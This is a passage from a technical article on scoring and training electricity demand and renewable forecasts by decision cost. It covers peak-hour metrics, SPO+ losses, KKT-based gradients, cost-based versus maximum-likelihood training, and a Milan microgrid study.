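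Once those days are excluded, however, the remaining figure doesn't measure how good the forecasts were when the grid was in trouble. Scoring them fairly would require an estimate of what demand would have been without the cuts. Even that would miss the more important prediction of how much generation would be available. Of the generating-unit outages in the inquiry, 81 percent happened at temperatures above the units' stated design limits. FERC and NERC recommended that generator owners tell operators what share of each unit's capacity to count on when cold weather is forecast.

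### Scoring only the peak hours

The most direct way to compare forecasts is by their decision cost, and dispatch studies have measured savings from training models on it. But calculating it requires solving a large optimisation problem repeatedly. Several methods that need less computation are designed to capture some of the same information.

The simplest fix is to calculate the error for the important hours alone. On the invented day, Forecast A has an error of 25 MW in the evening and Forecast B an error of 5 MW, so ranking the forecasts by error now gives the same order as ranking them by cost.

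Scoring forecasts only in high-demand periods can also change how methods rank on real data. *Peak-Aware Short-Term Load Forecasting Across Distribution Grid Aggregation Levels* (Chattopadhyay, Oelhaf et al., 2026) compared six forecasting methods on 485 British feeders, the local cables that supply groups of homes. It measured errors as a share of each feeder's recent near-peak demand. Averaging demand at the same time of day over the past week gave the lowest overall error of the six, 9.1 percent, but the highest error in high-demand periods, 19.9 percent. Chronos-2, a large pretrained model, had an error of 9.4 percent overall and 13.8 percent in high-demand periods.

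This comparison can favour forecasts that exaggerate, because the researchers identified the high-demand periods by looking at actual demand. Suppose demand in a certain hour is 100 MW nine times out of ten and 200 MW the rest of the time, and nobody can tell in advance which it will be. If a score counts only the hours when demand exceeded 150 MW, a forecaster who always predicts 200 MW gets a perfect score, because the score leaves out the nine times the forecast was too high.

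Always predicting 200 MW is the cheapest choice if a shortfall costs €1,000 per MWh and a surplus €10. But if a shortfall costs only €50 per MWh, always predicting 200 MW costs €900 an hour on average, while always predicting 100 MW costs €500. Predicting 200 MW gets the better peak-only score in both cases.

Some of Chronos-2's advantage may come from this effect. The model can produce a range of quantiles, and instead of the median, Chattopadhyay and colleagues used quantiles chosen partly by their error in high-demand periods. For feeders, they used the level that demand had a 70 percent chance of staying below, according to the model. In their validation tests on substations, moving from the 65 to the 70 percent level reduced the high-demand error by 7 percent but eliminated the model's lead in overall accuracy. Exaggeration can't be the whole explanation, though, because Chronos-2 had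 the smallest error in both high-demand and other periods for larger areas in Swiss data.

The remedy is to choose the hours using only what the forecaster could have known beforehand, such as the time of day or the predicted temperature. ERCOT does something like this when it pays its two suppliers of wind forecasts. It looks at performance in hours when demand has historically tended to rise while wind output falls, rather than relying on a single monthly average. It also looks at hours when wind output actually dropped by more than 2,000 MW. The second set of hours depends on the outcome, so a supplier could improve its results by predicting steep drops too often, unless false alarms in other hours also cost it money.

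### Counting shortfalls and false alarms

*Reliable Grid Forecasting* proposes the under-prediction rate, the share of hours in which demand was higher than the forecast. It is easy to understand and, unlike the mean absolute error, reflects the direction of errors. But it does not measure their size, so being 1 MW short counts as much as being 1,000 MW short, and a forecaster can reduce the rate to zero by predicting far too much demand.

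*Reliable Grid Forecasting* shows that training can produce this result. The researchers trained a neural network called iTransformer on California demand in three ways. They calculated how much reserve, as a percentage of the forecast, an operator would need to cover 99.5 percent of the errors where the forecast was too low.

| Training | Average error (%) | Under-prediction rate (%) | Reserve needed (%) | Average over-forecast (MW) |
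|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 9.34 | 50.6 | 28.7 | 109 |
| Several quantiles, with most weight on the extremes | 10.08 | 21.2 | 13.8 | 1,862 |
| The same, with a penalty for over-forecasting | 5.04 | 38.4 | 15.2 | 456 |

The second version looks much safer than the first, but much of the improvement comes from raising the whole forecast. An operator using it would need less reserve on paper but would schedule an extra 1,862 MW on average. The researchers call this "fake safety". The penalty solved most of the problem for iTransformer, but for another network it increased the average over-forecast from 480 to 2,027 MW. The researchers recommend always reporting the average over-forecast next to any measure of shortfalls.

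A score can also count false alarms directly. *Probabilistic Low-Voltage Peak Load Forecasting with Time Series Foundation Models* (Kaas, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) compared predicted and actual peaks on 200 German feeders, defining a peak as an hour-long average load above 40 percent of the feeder's maximum. It scored the forecasts with F1, which combines the share of actual peaks that the model predicted with the share of predicted peaks that occurred.

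When Kaas and colleagues used each model's 95th percentile instead of its central forecast, the models caught more of the peaks but also raised more false alarms, and the best F1 score for consumption peaks fell from 0.75 to 0.67. However, F1 gives a miss and a false alarm the same weight, so it is a poor fit for a grid where one costs a hundred times as much as the other.

### Learning what to weight

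A weighted form of the continuous ranked probability score can emphasize high demand without rewarding exaggerated forecasts. It multiplies the squared difference at each level of demand by a weight that can be larger for higher levels. It still includes every hour, regardless of what demand turned out to be.

In the example with demand of 100 or 200 MW, suppose the score gives weight only to levels above 150 MW. A forecaster who always predicts 200 MW gets an average score of 45, where lower is better. One who always predicts 100 MW gets 5, and one who honestly reports a 90 percent chance of 100 MW and a 10 percent chance of 200 MW gets 4.5. The first forecaster's false alarms now count because, in the nine low-demand hours, that forecaster wrongly predicted demand above 150 MW.

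Shahroudi, Komisarenko and Kull (2025), in *Aligning the Evaluation of Probabilistic Predictions with Downstream Value*, train a neural network to learn the weights from past forecasts, outcomes and profits. The network stretches some parts of the demand scale and compresses others, then calculates the usual score on the new scale. They prove that the score remains proper if the network applies the same reversible transformation to forecasts and outcomes and then only rescales the result.

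The method was tested on a seafood distributor that decides each month how much tuna to buy, a newsvendor problem. The test measured how closely each score's ranking of the forecasts matched the ranking by profit, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. The ordinary score averaged 0.15 and the learned score 0.73.

Dispatch would probably be harder because the cost of an error also depends on which limits bind at the time, while the learned score depends only on the forecast and the outcome. The score also gives a miss and a false alarm the same weight at any given level. Shahroudi and colleagues warn that the score may fail on new data if the training examples are unrepresentative, and they suggest adding information such as prices. Blackouts are rare, so a grid's records contain few examples of the errors that matter most.

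### How operators adjust forecasts

Operators were dealing with these problems long before researchers proposed new scores. All the regional operators in the United States let their staff adjust the forecasts used by their market software. In California, large upward adjustments became common in 2017 during the steep morning and evening climbs in demand minus wind and solar output. This fits the ramp mechanism, since a higher forecast makes the software start more generation and hold more in reserve before the climb begins.

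The adjustments vary considerably in size. In 2025, the evening average was about 1,400 MW, roughly 400 MW below the highest averages of the two previous years, while the morning average rose from about 70 MW in 2024 to 770 MW. According to California ISO, operators made most of the midday adjustments of 2,500 MW or more on two days in March when solar output was unusually low.

The effect on prices appears to have been modest in 2025, when evening prices in the 15-minute market were only slightly higher than in the 5-minute market. Speakers at CAISO's *Market Performance and Planning Forum* (2026), the grid operator's own briefing, reported that better market processes had reduced the need for adjustments and lowered costs. But if a forecasting model predicts high because it has a margin built in, and operators unknowingly add their usual one, customers could pay for both. Keeping the forecast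 unbiased and adding the margin separately avoids this.

California's operators keep the two separate in a check they run after the day-ahead market closes, to make sure enough power stations will be available. They can add a margin large enough to cover a chosen percentile of the uncertainty in demand net of wind and solar. The last column of the table shows the ratio of shortfall cost to surplus cost at which each percentile would be the cheapest choice, calculated with the newsvendor formula.

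| Margin in 2025 | Share of days (%) | Implied cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | – |
| 50th percentile | 33 | 1 |
| 75th percentile | 11 | 3 |
| 97.5th percentile | 4 | 39 |

The operators may not have reasoned in these terms, but their choices suggest that they consider shortfalls a serious danger on only a few days a year. California ISO's market monitors use the same figures to question a plan for a new type of reserve. The reserve would initially cover the 90th percentile of uncertainty, and the operator will consider raising this to the 97.5th percentile for every hour of every day. The monitors warn that the resulting demand for reserves may be much too high in most hours.

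## Training a model on the cost of its decisions

California's operators choose their margins by hand. Decision-focused learning instead trains the forecasting model on the cost of past decisions, so the forecast itself includes any margin worth having. This is harder than ordinary training because the forecast has to go through a solver, the software that finds the cheapest schedule, before its cost can be calculated.

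### One training step

A model contains adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training changes them a little at a time to reduce a loss, which in ordinary training is the squared error. The gradient gives the direction of each change, because it measures how much the loss would rise if a parameter rose slightly. With decision cost as the loss, one step runs as follows:

1. The model forecasts demand from the weather, the date and recent demand.
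2. The solver turns the forecast into a schedule.
3. The training program looks up what demand actually was, works out the balancing the schedule would have needed, and adds up the decision cost.
4. It calculates the gradient of that cost and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it.

The last step multiplies three slopes. With θ for a parameter, ŷ for the forecast, z for the schedule and C for the cost:

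dC/dθ = dC/dz · dz/dŷ · dŷ/dθ

The first slope comes from prices. The second, which measures how the schedule changes when the forecast changes, is new. Ordinary training software already calculates the third.

Suppose generation costs $10 per MWh, each missing MWh costs $100, and the operator schedules exactly what the model forecasts, so the middle slope is 1. The forecast is 50 MWh. If demand was 60, one more MWh in the forecast would have added $10 of generation and avoided $100 of shortage, so the gradient is −90. If demand was 40, the extra MWh would have wasted $10, so the gradient is +10. Squared error would give gradients of −20 and +20. Training on cost therefore pushes the forecast up nine times as hard after a shortage as it pushes it down after a surplus. These adjustments balance when shortages happen in one hour out of ten, so the model learns the newsvendor quantile for these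 prices without anyone working out the formula.

### Why the gradient is often zero

In that example the schedule rose megawatt for megawatt with the forecast, but many decisions don't respond so smoothly. Suppose an operator needs 1 MWh tomorrow and can buy it from generator A or generator B, whose costs depend on fuel prices nobody knows yet. The model forecasts $30 for A and $40 for B, so the operator picks A. A actually costs $50 and B costs $40, so the regret is $10. The forecast for A was much too low, but raising it to $31 would not have changed the choice or the regret. The gradient of the regret with respect to the forecast for A is therefore zero, as it is at every forecast below $40. At $40 the choice switches to B, the regret drops from $10 to zero, and the gradient is undefined.

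The same thing happens in any linear program, a problem in which the costs and limits are linear in the quantities chosen. The possible schedules form a shape with flat sides, and one of its corners is always a cheapest schedule. As the forecast costs change, the cheapest corner usually stays the same for a while, then switches abruptly to another.

Forecasts of demand or wind cause less trouble because they change how much power the schedule must supply. The schedule changes continuously with the forecast, and only its slope changes abruptly, for example when a generator reaches its limit. The three main ways of getting a usable gradient suit different cases.

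### A substitute for regret

Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, deal with problems like the choice between A and B, in which the unknowns are the unit costs. They write the regret as the SPO loss, after the initials of the title:

SPO loss = cᵀw*(ĉ) − z*(c)

Here c is the list of actual costs and ĉ the list of forecast costs. The decision w*(ĉ) would be cheapest if the forecast were right, cᵀw*(ĉ) is what that decision actually costs, and z*(c) is the lowest achievable cost. If several decisions tie under the forecast, the loss uses the one with the highest actual cost. Otherwise a model could get a perfect score by forecasting zero for every cost, since all decisions would then tie.

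Minimising this loss directly is at least as hard as minimising the number of wrong answers in yes-or-no classification, which is intractable in many cases. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore replace it with a loss that is easier to minimise:

SPO+ loss = max over w of (c − 2ĉ)ᵀw + 2ĉᵀw*(c) − z*(c)

For generators A and B, with actual costs of $50 and $40, this simplifies to 10 − 2d, or zero if that is negative, where d is A's forecast cost minus B's.

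| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Choice | Regret | SPO+ loss | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | $40 | A | $10 | $30 | 400 |
| $39 | $40 | A | $10 | $12 | 121 |
| $42 | $40 | B | $0 | $6 | 64 |
| $45 | $40 | B | $0 | $0 | 25 |
| $90 | $60 | B | $0 | $0 | 2,000 |

Regret is the same in the first two rows, but the SPO+ loss falls by $2 for every dollar added to the forecast for A, so training can use that slope to adjust the forecast. The loss keeps falling for a while after the choice becomes correct, which leaves a safety margin. The forecasts in the last row are far too high but in the right order, so that row has by far the largest squared error and zero SPO+ loss.

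Elmachtoub and Grigas derive the SPO+ formula by raising the SPO loss in three steps. Any decision that is best under the forecast has a forecast cost of z*(ĉ), the lowest possible. For such decisions, subtracting α times the decision's forecast cost and adding back α times z*(ĉ) changes nothing, for any α. The first step lets w range over all possible decisions, not only those that are best under the forecast. In a linear program this makes no difference if α is large enough, because decisions with higher forecast costs are then heavily penalized. The second step fixes α at 2. The third replaces z*(ĉ) with the forecast cost of the decision that was actually best, which is close to z*(ĉ) if the forecast is good. No step can lower the value, so the SPO+ loss is never smaller than the regret. It is also convex in the forecast, so when the model is linear, gradient methods cannot get stuck in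 a local minimum that isn't global.

Its gradient (strictly a subgradient, since the loss has corners) is 2[w*(c) − w*(2ĉ − c)], twice the difference between two decisions. In the first row of the table, 2ĉ − c is $10 for A and $40 for B, so the solver picks A, but the best decision was B. The gradient is therefore −2 for A and +2 for B, so training raises the forecast for A and lowers the forecast for B. The solver only has to return a decision, and the training program can compute w*(c) once in advance.

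### What the substitute guarantees

A substitute for regret is useful only if making it small also makes regret small. Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that this holds for SPO+ with unlimited data and a model that can represent any relationship. Their proof also assumes that the costs can take any value, are spread symmetrically around their mean, and have a mean for which one decision is clearly best. Under these conditions, the forecast with the lowest average SPO+ loss is the mean cost, which also gives the lowest average regret. Minimizing squared error also gives the mean, without requiring symmetry, so this theorem is no reason to prefer SPO+.

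Without symmetry, SPO+ can lead to the wrong decision. Suppose A is $5 cheaper than B four times out of five and $45 more expensive the rest of the time, and nobody can tell which in advance. B is then $5 cheaper on average, and always choosing it gives an average regret of $4, compared with $9 for always choosing A. But the average SPO+ loss is lowest, at $10, when the model forecasts that A will be $2.50 cheaper, which leads the operator to choose A. Forecasting the correct average difference gives an average SPO+ loss of $19. Adding slight random variation to the costs hardly changes the result. Electricity prices can easily be this asymmetric because they occasionally spike.

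With limited data, training only gets close to the lowest possible SPO+ loss. In *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method*, Liu and Grigas (2021) calculate how close it must get to guarantee a given level of regret. For linear programs, halving the guaranteed regret requires getting four times as close to the minimum, which takes about 16 times as many examples. If the set of possible decisions has a smoothly curved boundary instead of corners, getting twice as close is enough, which takes four times as many examples. These results assume that the distribution is symmetric and not too concentrated around a few values, and that the model family contains the true mean.

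Squared error has the better guarantee for linear programs, and its bound halves when the data quadruples. These are worst-case bounds, so SPO+ may learn faster in practice, and Liu and Grigas leave open whether its bound can be improved. But SPO+ has no advantage in theory when the model can represent the truth, so its advantage has to come from cases where the model can't.

### Differentiating the optimality conditions

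The second method calculates the middle slope, dz/dŷ, from the equations that the best schedule satisfies. For a convex problem, these are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. They require that the schedule stay within every limit, that only binding limits have a price, and that no small change within the limits would save money.

Suppose generator A costs 0.1a² dollars to produce a MWh, and generator B costs 0.3b² dollars to produce b MWh. The forecast is 80 MWh. At the cheapest schedule the last MWh costs the same from either generator, so the conditions are:

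0.2a = 0.6b and a + b = 80

The solution is 60 MWh from A and 20 MWh from B, and the last MWh from each costs $12. Differentiating both equations shows how the solution changes as the forecast rises. A's output must rise three times as fast as B's, and the two increases must add up to 1 MWh for each extra MWh forecast, so A supplies 0.75 MWh and B supplies 0.25 MWh. If A could produce at most 50 MWh, it would already be at its limit, and B would supply all of each extra MWh.

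A real grid has thousands of such equations, and the training program solves them together as one linear system. Xu and Teng prove that, under standard conditions, the program can leave out every limit that doesn't bind, as the example does when A is below its maximum. The remaining system is much smaller and gives the same answer.

Linear programs also make the slope hard to use. If A and B had the same constant cost per MWh, any split between them would cost the same, so the equations would have no single solution and the slope would be undefined. When the model forecasts unit costs, as in the SPO example, the slope exists but is zero almost everywhere.

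A common remedy is to add a small quadratic cost during training. Suppose the training program adds $10 times the sum of the squared shares bought from A and B. With forecasts of $30 for A and $40 for B, the best decision is to buy 75 percent from A and 25 percent from B, and each dollar added to the forecast for A moves another 2.5 percentage points to B. The gradient is no longer zero, but the model trains on a blended decision that the operator would never make. A smaller quadratic term reduces this distortion but brings back the sudden jump.

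### Losses built from day-ahead and real-time prices

The SPO loss does not fit dispatch well, because dispatch usually depends on forecasts of demand or wind and its cost arises in two stages. *Deriving Loss Function for Value-oriented Renewable Energy Forecasting* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2023) derives a loss for this two-stage case, in which the operator covers errors in a day-ahead wind forecast with flexible resources on the day.

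If both stages are linear programs, the total cost is a piecewise linear function of the forecast. Each piece corresponds to one set of binding limits, and the researchers calculate all the pieces before training begins. Their example, which uses 28 kW of wind capacity and invented prices, has three pieces.

| Forecast compared with actual wind | Saved day-ahead per extra kW forecast | Cost on the day per extra kW forecast | Net change in cost |
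|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | $30 | $20 | −$10 |
| Too high by up to 10 kW | $30 | $100 | +$70 |
| Too high by more than 10 kW | $30 | $200 | +$170 |

The $20 in the first row is what surplus wind would have earned. The other two rows reflect a cheap flexible resource that can supply up to 10 kW and an expensive one that supplies the rest. If actual wind is 10 kW, a forecast of 8 kW costs $20 more than a perfect forecast, a forecast of 12 kW costs $140 more, and a forecast of 25 kW costs $1,550 more. A model trained on this loss will forecast low. If errors never exceeded 10 kW, the best forecast would be the level that the wind has a one in eight chance of falling below.

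The slope of each piece matches the one the KKT conditions would give, but the training program can look it up instead of solving the dispatch problem for every example in every round. The loss also works with models based on decision trees, which are hard to include in a chain of derivatives. However, the example treats each hour separately and ignores ramp limits. The number of pieces can be as large as the number of cases in the first stage times the number in the second, so listing them all is probably impractical for a large grid.

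The earlier method of Zhang, Jia and colleagues does include ramp limits. Instead of listing all the pieces, it solves both stages for each training example and takes two prices from the solutions: λ, the cost of one more unit of power a day ahead, and ν, the cost or value of one more unit on the day. With y for actual wind, the loss for that hour is:

(λ − ν)(y − ŷ)

With the prices in the table, a surplus gives λ − ν = 30 − 20 = 10, so each kW of surplus adds $10. A small shortage gives 30 − 100 = −70, and since y − ŷ is also negative, each missing kW adds $70. The prices stay the same for small changes in the forecast, so the formula is exact for those changes. The program updates the prices after every step.

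### Computing time and on-off decisions

Both teams compared their method with differentiating the optimality conditions and with ordinary training on squared error. Their grids were tiny, with two slow generators and no network.

| Training time | Squared error | Loss from prices | Differentiated conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Wen and colleagues | 3 seconds | 1 min 4 s | 23 min |
| Zhang, Jia and colleagues | 8 seconds | 3 min 50 s | 45 min |

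On the 118-node network that Xu and Teng use, one pass through the training data took 39 minutes with the standard software for differentiating through a solver and under 10 minutes with theirs. Training solves the same problem many thousands of times with slightly different numbers, so their software reuses earlier calculations and can start each search from the previous solution for the same day.

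They also tested a loss that takes less computation. It compares the planned cost of the schedule made from the forecast with that of the schedule made from actual demand and renewable output. Its gradient needs only prices that the solver has already produced, and a pass took less than two minutes. But this loss leaves out balancing, so if a forecast is too high in one hour and too low in another, the errors can cancel out in the planned cost, even though both would be expensive on the day.

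On-off decisions make the gradient problem worse. A power station is either running or not, so a small change in the forecast usually changes nothing and occasionally starts up a whole station. SPO+ can handle this because it needs only the solver's decisions, but the solver then has to find the best on-off plan for every training example, which is slow on a large grid. Zhang, Jia and colleagues let each station take any value between 0 (off) and 1 (on) during training, then restore the on-off rule when they test the forecasts. Their model still led to lower costs than the one trained for accuracy at each level of wind capacity they tried, even though real stations cannot be partly on.

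Training on decision cost takes a lot of computation, so it makes sense to start with a model that is already accurate. Xu and Teng first train on squared error and then fine-tune on decision cost for four passes. Most of the learning happens in the first, faster stage, and fine-tuning starts with a model that already produces sensible schedules. Squared error can also stay in the loss throughout. Elmachtoub and Grigas suggest mixing it with the SPO loss, which doesn't change if every forecast cost doubles and so can't keep the forecasts realistic by itself.

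### When training on cost should help

The main advantage of training on cost is that it puts a model's errors where they don't affect the decision. Elmachtoub and Grigas illustrate this with a choice between two routes. The cost of each route is a curved function of a single input, but the model can only fit straight lines, so it can't be right everywhere. Lines fitted by squared error follow the data closely but cross in the wrong place, so the model picks the wrong route for a range of inputs. Lines fitted on the SPO loss cross in the right place and lead to the best choice in all 20 training examples, even though they look nothing like the data.

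This is an example of a misspecified model. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, show that misspecification largely determines which kind of training is better. They compare two ways of fitting a probability model. The ordinary way is to pick the parameters that make the past data most probable (maximum likelihood), then find the best decision for the fitted model. The cost-based way is to pick the parameters whose decisions would have cost least on the past data.

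If the model is misspecified, regret generally does not go to zero under either method, however much data there is. With enough data, cost-based training finds the lowest-cost decision rule the model family allows. Maximum likelihood chooses from the same family, so its regret can't settle at a lower level.

If the model family does contain the true distribution, regret goes to zero under both methods as the data grows, and the order reverses. With ample data, maximum likelihood has lower average regret than cost-based training and is no more likely to exceed any given amount of regret.

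For example, an operator schedules generation for an hour in which each missing MWh costs $90 and each surplus MWh costs $10, so the best schedule is the 90th percentile of demand. The model assumes that demand follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 MWh and an unknown mean, which puts the 90th percentile 12.8 MWh above the mean. Maximum likelihood estimates the mean as the average of past demand, so the schedule is that average plus 12.8 MWh. Cost-based training picks the mean that would have led to the lowest cost in the past, which puts the schedule at the level that past demand exceeded in one hour out of ten.

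The table gives the average regret per hour, calculated with standard large-sample formulas.

| True standard deviation | Past hours used | Maximum likelihood | Cost-based training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MWh (model correct) | 100 | $0.88 | $2.56 |
| 10 MWh (model correct) | 1,000 | $0.09 | $0.26 |
| 11 MWh | 100 | $2.49 | $2.82 |
| 11 MWh | 1,000 | $1.49 | $0.28 |
| 20 MWh | 100 | $96 | $5.13 |
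| 20 MWh | 1,000 | $93 | $0.51 |

When the model is correct, maximum likelihood does better because it uses all the information in the data. An hour with unusually low demand is evidence about the mean, and therefore about the 90th percentile. Cost-based training uses only whether demand was above or below the schedule, so an hour 50 MWh below it has the same effect as an hour 1 MWh below it. The Cramér–Rao bound implies that in large samples no other standard method can estimate the parameters of a correct model more precisely than maximum likelihood. Elmachtoub and colleagues base their proof on this bound.

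When the true standard deviation is 20 MWh, maximum likelihood estimates the mean correctly but adds only 12.8 MWh to it instead of the 25.6 needed, and more data can't fix this. Cost-based training picks a mean that is 12.8 MWh too high, which makes up for the shortfall. The rows for 11 MWh are probably closer to practice, where most models are slightly wrong. Maximum likelihood is still the better way to fit the slightly wrong model with 100 past hours, but not with 1,000. Which method is better depends on whether the model's built-in error is larger than the extra noise from cost-based training.

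Experiments with artificial data fit this pattern. Liu and Grigas trained models to choose among 50 investments and made the true relationship increasingly curved. Linear models trained on squared error, absolute error, SPO and SPO+ all did about equally well when the relationship was straight or nearly so, but SPO and SPO+ did clearly better when it was strongly curved. Small neural networks showed a similar pattern, so a flexible model does not remove the advantage. In the shortest-path tests of Elmachtoub and Grigas, a linear model trained on SPO+ beat random forests, a much more flexible method, when the true relationship was highly curved.

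The theorem assumes that the best decision changes smoothly with the parameters. This is not true of linear programs with unknown costs, although Elmachtoub and colleagues cite earlier work that found a similar advantage for ordinary estimation in that case. The theorem's basic form, which has no inputs such as weather, also requires the model to have no more parameters than there are quantities to decide, which excludes large neural networks.

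In the theorem, maximum likelihood produces a whole distribution, and the decision maker then optimises over it. In dispatch, an accuracy-trained model typically produces only the mean, and the operator schedules as if the mean were certain, so the theorem doesn't justify this practice either. Cost-based training can therefore help in dispatch even when the forecasting model is perfectly specified, because it replaces the mean with a number that is more useful for scheduling.

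### If the costs are wrong or change

A model trained on one set of prices may do badly under another. Zhang, Jia and colleagues tested this by changing the price of covering shortages after training. With prices of $90 and $100 per kW for the two flexible resources, the cost-trained model led to an average cost of $35,511, compared with $37,905 for the accuracy-trained one. With prices of $5 and $15, the cost-trained model was 11 percent more expensive, at $27,578 compared with $24,881. It had learned to forecast little wind because shortages were expensive, but low forecasts raise costs when covering a shortage is cheaper than scheduling power in advance.

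The operator can retrain the model when prices change, which takes minutes on a small grid but much longer on a large one. Zhang, Jia and colleagues suggest including price changes in the training but have not yet tried it. The cost estimate also doesn't have to be exact; the main danger is a change that reverses which error is worse. In the bell-curve example with a standard deviation of 10 MWh, suppose a missing MWh actually costs $190 instead of $90. The operator should then schedule the 95th percentile instead of the 90th, but scheduling the 90th costs only 8 percent more than the best schedule. Scheduling the median, as if shortages and surpluses cost the same, costs almost four times as much as the best schedule. Training on squared error likewise assumes that errors of the same size are equally bad in both directions.

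The inputs can be wrong as well. Weather data often covers a region rather than the exact site of a wind farm, and a solver can turn a small forecast error into a very different decision. *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (Caunhye, Lu and Martin-Barragan, 2026) changes the SPO loss so that the model trains against the worst input errors within a chosen range. In the paper's experiments, this led to consistently better decisions on new data than standard SPO training. Someone still has to decide how large the errors might be.

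### If other people use the forecast

A forecast that suits one operator's costs can mislead other users. At 28 kW of capacity, the cost-trained model of Zhang, Wen and colleagues had a root mean squared error of 7.5 kW, compared with 5.1 kW for the accuracy-trained one, because training on cost led it to forecast too little wind. A wind farm owner who used it to estimate next month's income would expect too little. SPO-trained forecasts can be even less useful to others, since only the order of the costs may be right. Operators would also find it harder to notice a fault in such a model, because comparing its forecasts with actual wind no longer shows whether it is working.

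An operator can avoid most of this by keeping two forecasts, an accurate one to publish and one trained on cost to feed into its own scheduling software. Zhang, Jia and colleagues say they do not aim to replace forecasts trained for accuracy. The cost-trained forecast is better understood as an instruction to the software, and the operator should label it that way so that staff don't add a second margin. The operator can check it by running past days through the dispatch problem and comparing the costs.

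### If a probability forecast would do as well

Stochastic dispatch plans for many possible outcomes, so it can account for unequal costs without a biased forecast. Zhang, Jia and colleagues compared their cost-trained forecast with stochastic dispatch using 200 wind scenarios per decision. The average costs were almost identical, $35,846 for the cost-trained forecast and $35,837 for stochastic dispatch. Most of the benefit of training on cost in this case therefore came from accounting for uncertainty and unequal prices, and a good probability forecast can also do that.

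The main difference was speed. Excluding training, the test period took 419 seconds with stochastic dispatch and 3.4 seconds with the single forecast. The test covered about 73 days, so stochastic dispatch needed less than six seconds a day, and an operator of such a small grid could easily wait that long. Using a single forecast matters more on a large network, where including hundreds of scenarios makes an already big problem many times larger, and for operators whose market software accepts only one forecast.

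Stochastic dispatch handles changing prices better because the operator can enter the new prices and keep the same scenarios. For the same reason, a correct probability forecast works for every user, whatever their costs. But scenarios for a real grid must capture how demand, wind and sun vary together across many places and hours, and a model of these relationships will almost certainly be misspecified. Operators can combine the two approaches by training the probability model on decision cost, as in the cost-based method of Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues.

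## What experiments in energy dispatch have found

To measure the benefit of training forecasts on cost, researchers usually replay recorded weather, demand and prices through a simulated grid, once with accuracy-trained forecasts and once with cost-trained ones, and compare the total costs. The cost-trained forecasts often save between 2 and 5 percent, although results range from 0.2 to 30.6 percent. Zhang, Wang and Hug's neural networks saved roughly 2.5 percent of total cost. Savings tend to be largest where operators have few ways to correct a mistake. In several experiments, however, a simpler method achieved most of the saving.

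### A small grid in Milan

The largest saving comes from the industrial grid in Milan that Saleptsis and colleagues modelled. It has solar panels that produce up to 23.5 kW, a battery with 35 kWh of usable capacity, and a car-charging load of up to 25 kW. The solar data came from panels at the Politecnico di Milano. The load data came from a workplace car park with 52 charging stations, and the researchers scaled it down to fit. Imported electricity cost an average of €0.23 per kWh, and the operator knew the prices in advance.

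The records covered 464 days in 15-minute steps. The researchers used 320 days for training, 80 to decide when to stop training, and the last 64 for testing. They trained one neural network to forecast the load accurately and another to keep costs low, and did the same for solar output. Each network used the past three days to forecast the next 24 hours. The researchers first trained the cost-trained networks on squared error.

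The researchers then tested eight pairings of load and solar forecasts. In four, the operator had to forecast both quantities, and in the other four, the operator knew one exactly. As a benchmark, they calculated the cost with perfect foresight of both. They ran every test with a 40 kW connection to the main grid and again with an 18 kW connection.

| Load forecast | Solar forecast | Cost at 40 kW | Load shed at 40 kW (kWh) | Cost at 18 kW | Load shed at 18 kW (kWh) |
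|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-trained | Accuracy-trained | €1,887 | 20.4 | €2,859 | 279.4 |
| Accuracy-trained | Cost-trained | €1,854 | 12.3 | €2,390 | 151.4 |
| Cost-trained | Accuracy-trained | €1,818 | 0.0 | €2,087 | 68.4 |
| Cost-trained | Cost-trained | €1,815 | 0.0 | €1,984 | 33.5 |
| Accuracy-trained | Known | €1,873 | 17.9 | €2,667 | 228.3 |
| Cost-trained | Known | €1,814 | 0.1 | €1,982 | 39.4 |
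| Known | Accuracy-trained | €1,829 | 18.0 | €2,426 | 175.3 |
| Known | Cost-trained | €1,774 | 3.6 | €1,795 | 0.0 |
| Known | Known | €1,755 | 0.0 | €1,772 | 0.0 |

When the operator had to forecast both load and solar output, training both networks on cost reduced total cost by 3.78 percent with the 40 kW connection and by 30.60 percent with the 18 kW connection. The cost-trained forecasts were less accurate in both cases. With the 40 kW connection, their average errors were 2.408 kW for load and 0.495 kW for solar, compared with 1.945 kW and 0.471 kW for the accuracy-trained networks. With the 18 kW connection, their average errors were 2.101 kW for load and 0.738 kW for solar.

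The savings are larger as a share of regret than as a share of total cost, because most of the total cost would remain even with a perfect forecast. Training on cost removed 54 percent of the regret at 40 kW and 80 percent at 18 kW.

### Why a smaller connection increased the saving

Suppose the operator plans to charge the battery at 10 kW in an hour when demand should be 5 kW, and demand turns out to be 12 kW. The site needs 22 kW instead of 15 kW. With a 40 kW connection, the operator buys the extra 7 kWh for about €1.60. With an 18 kW connection, the operator can buy only 3 kWh more and has to leave 4 kWh of demand unserved. The researchers set the penalty for unserved demand at €4 per kWh, so the same forecast error costs almost €17.

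A forecast of 12 kW would have prevented this. Planned demand and charging together must stay within the import limit, so the operator would have charged the battery at 6 kW and moved the rest of the charging to another hour. The cost-trained load network learned to forecast high at critical times, which leaves part of the connection's capacity free.

Reducing the connection limit from 40 to 18 kW raised the cost by 1 percent with perfect foresight, 9 percent with the cost-trained forecasts, and 52 percent with the accuracy-trained ones.

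Most of the saving came from the load forecast. Replacing only the load network with its cost-trained version achieved 97 percent of the full saving at 40 kW and 88 percent at 18 kW. Replacing only the solar network achieved 46 and 54 percent. These shares add up to more than 100 percent because the two replacements prevent some of the same shortages.

The load network had no such lead when the operator knew the other quantity exactly, with training on cost at 40 kW saving 3.2 percent for load and 3.0 percent for solar. This is probably because a margin in the load forecast also protects against errors in the solar forecast. A margin in the solar forecast is less useful against load errors, because the network can't lower its forecast at night, when it is already zero.

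### The price of load shedding

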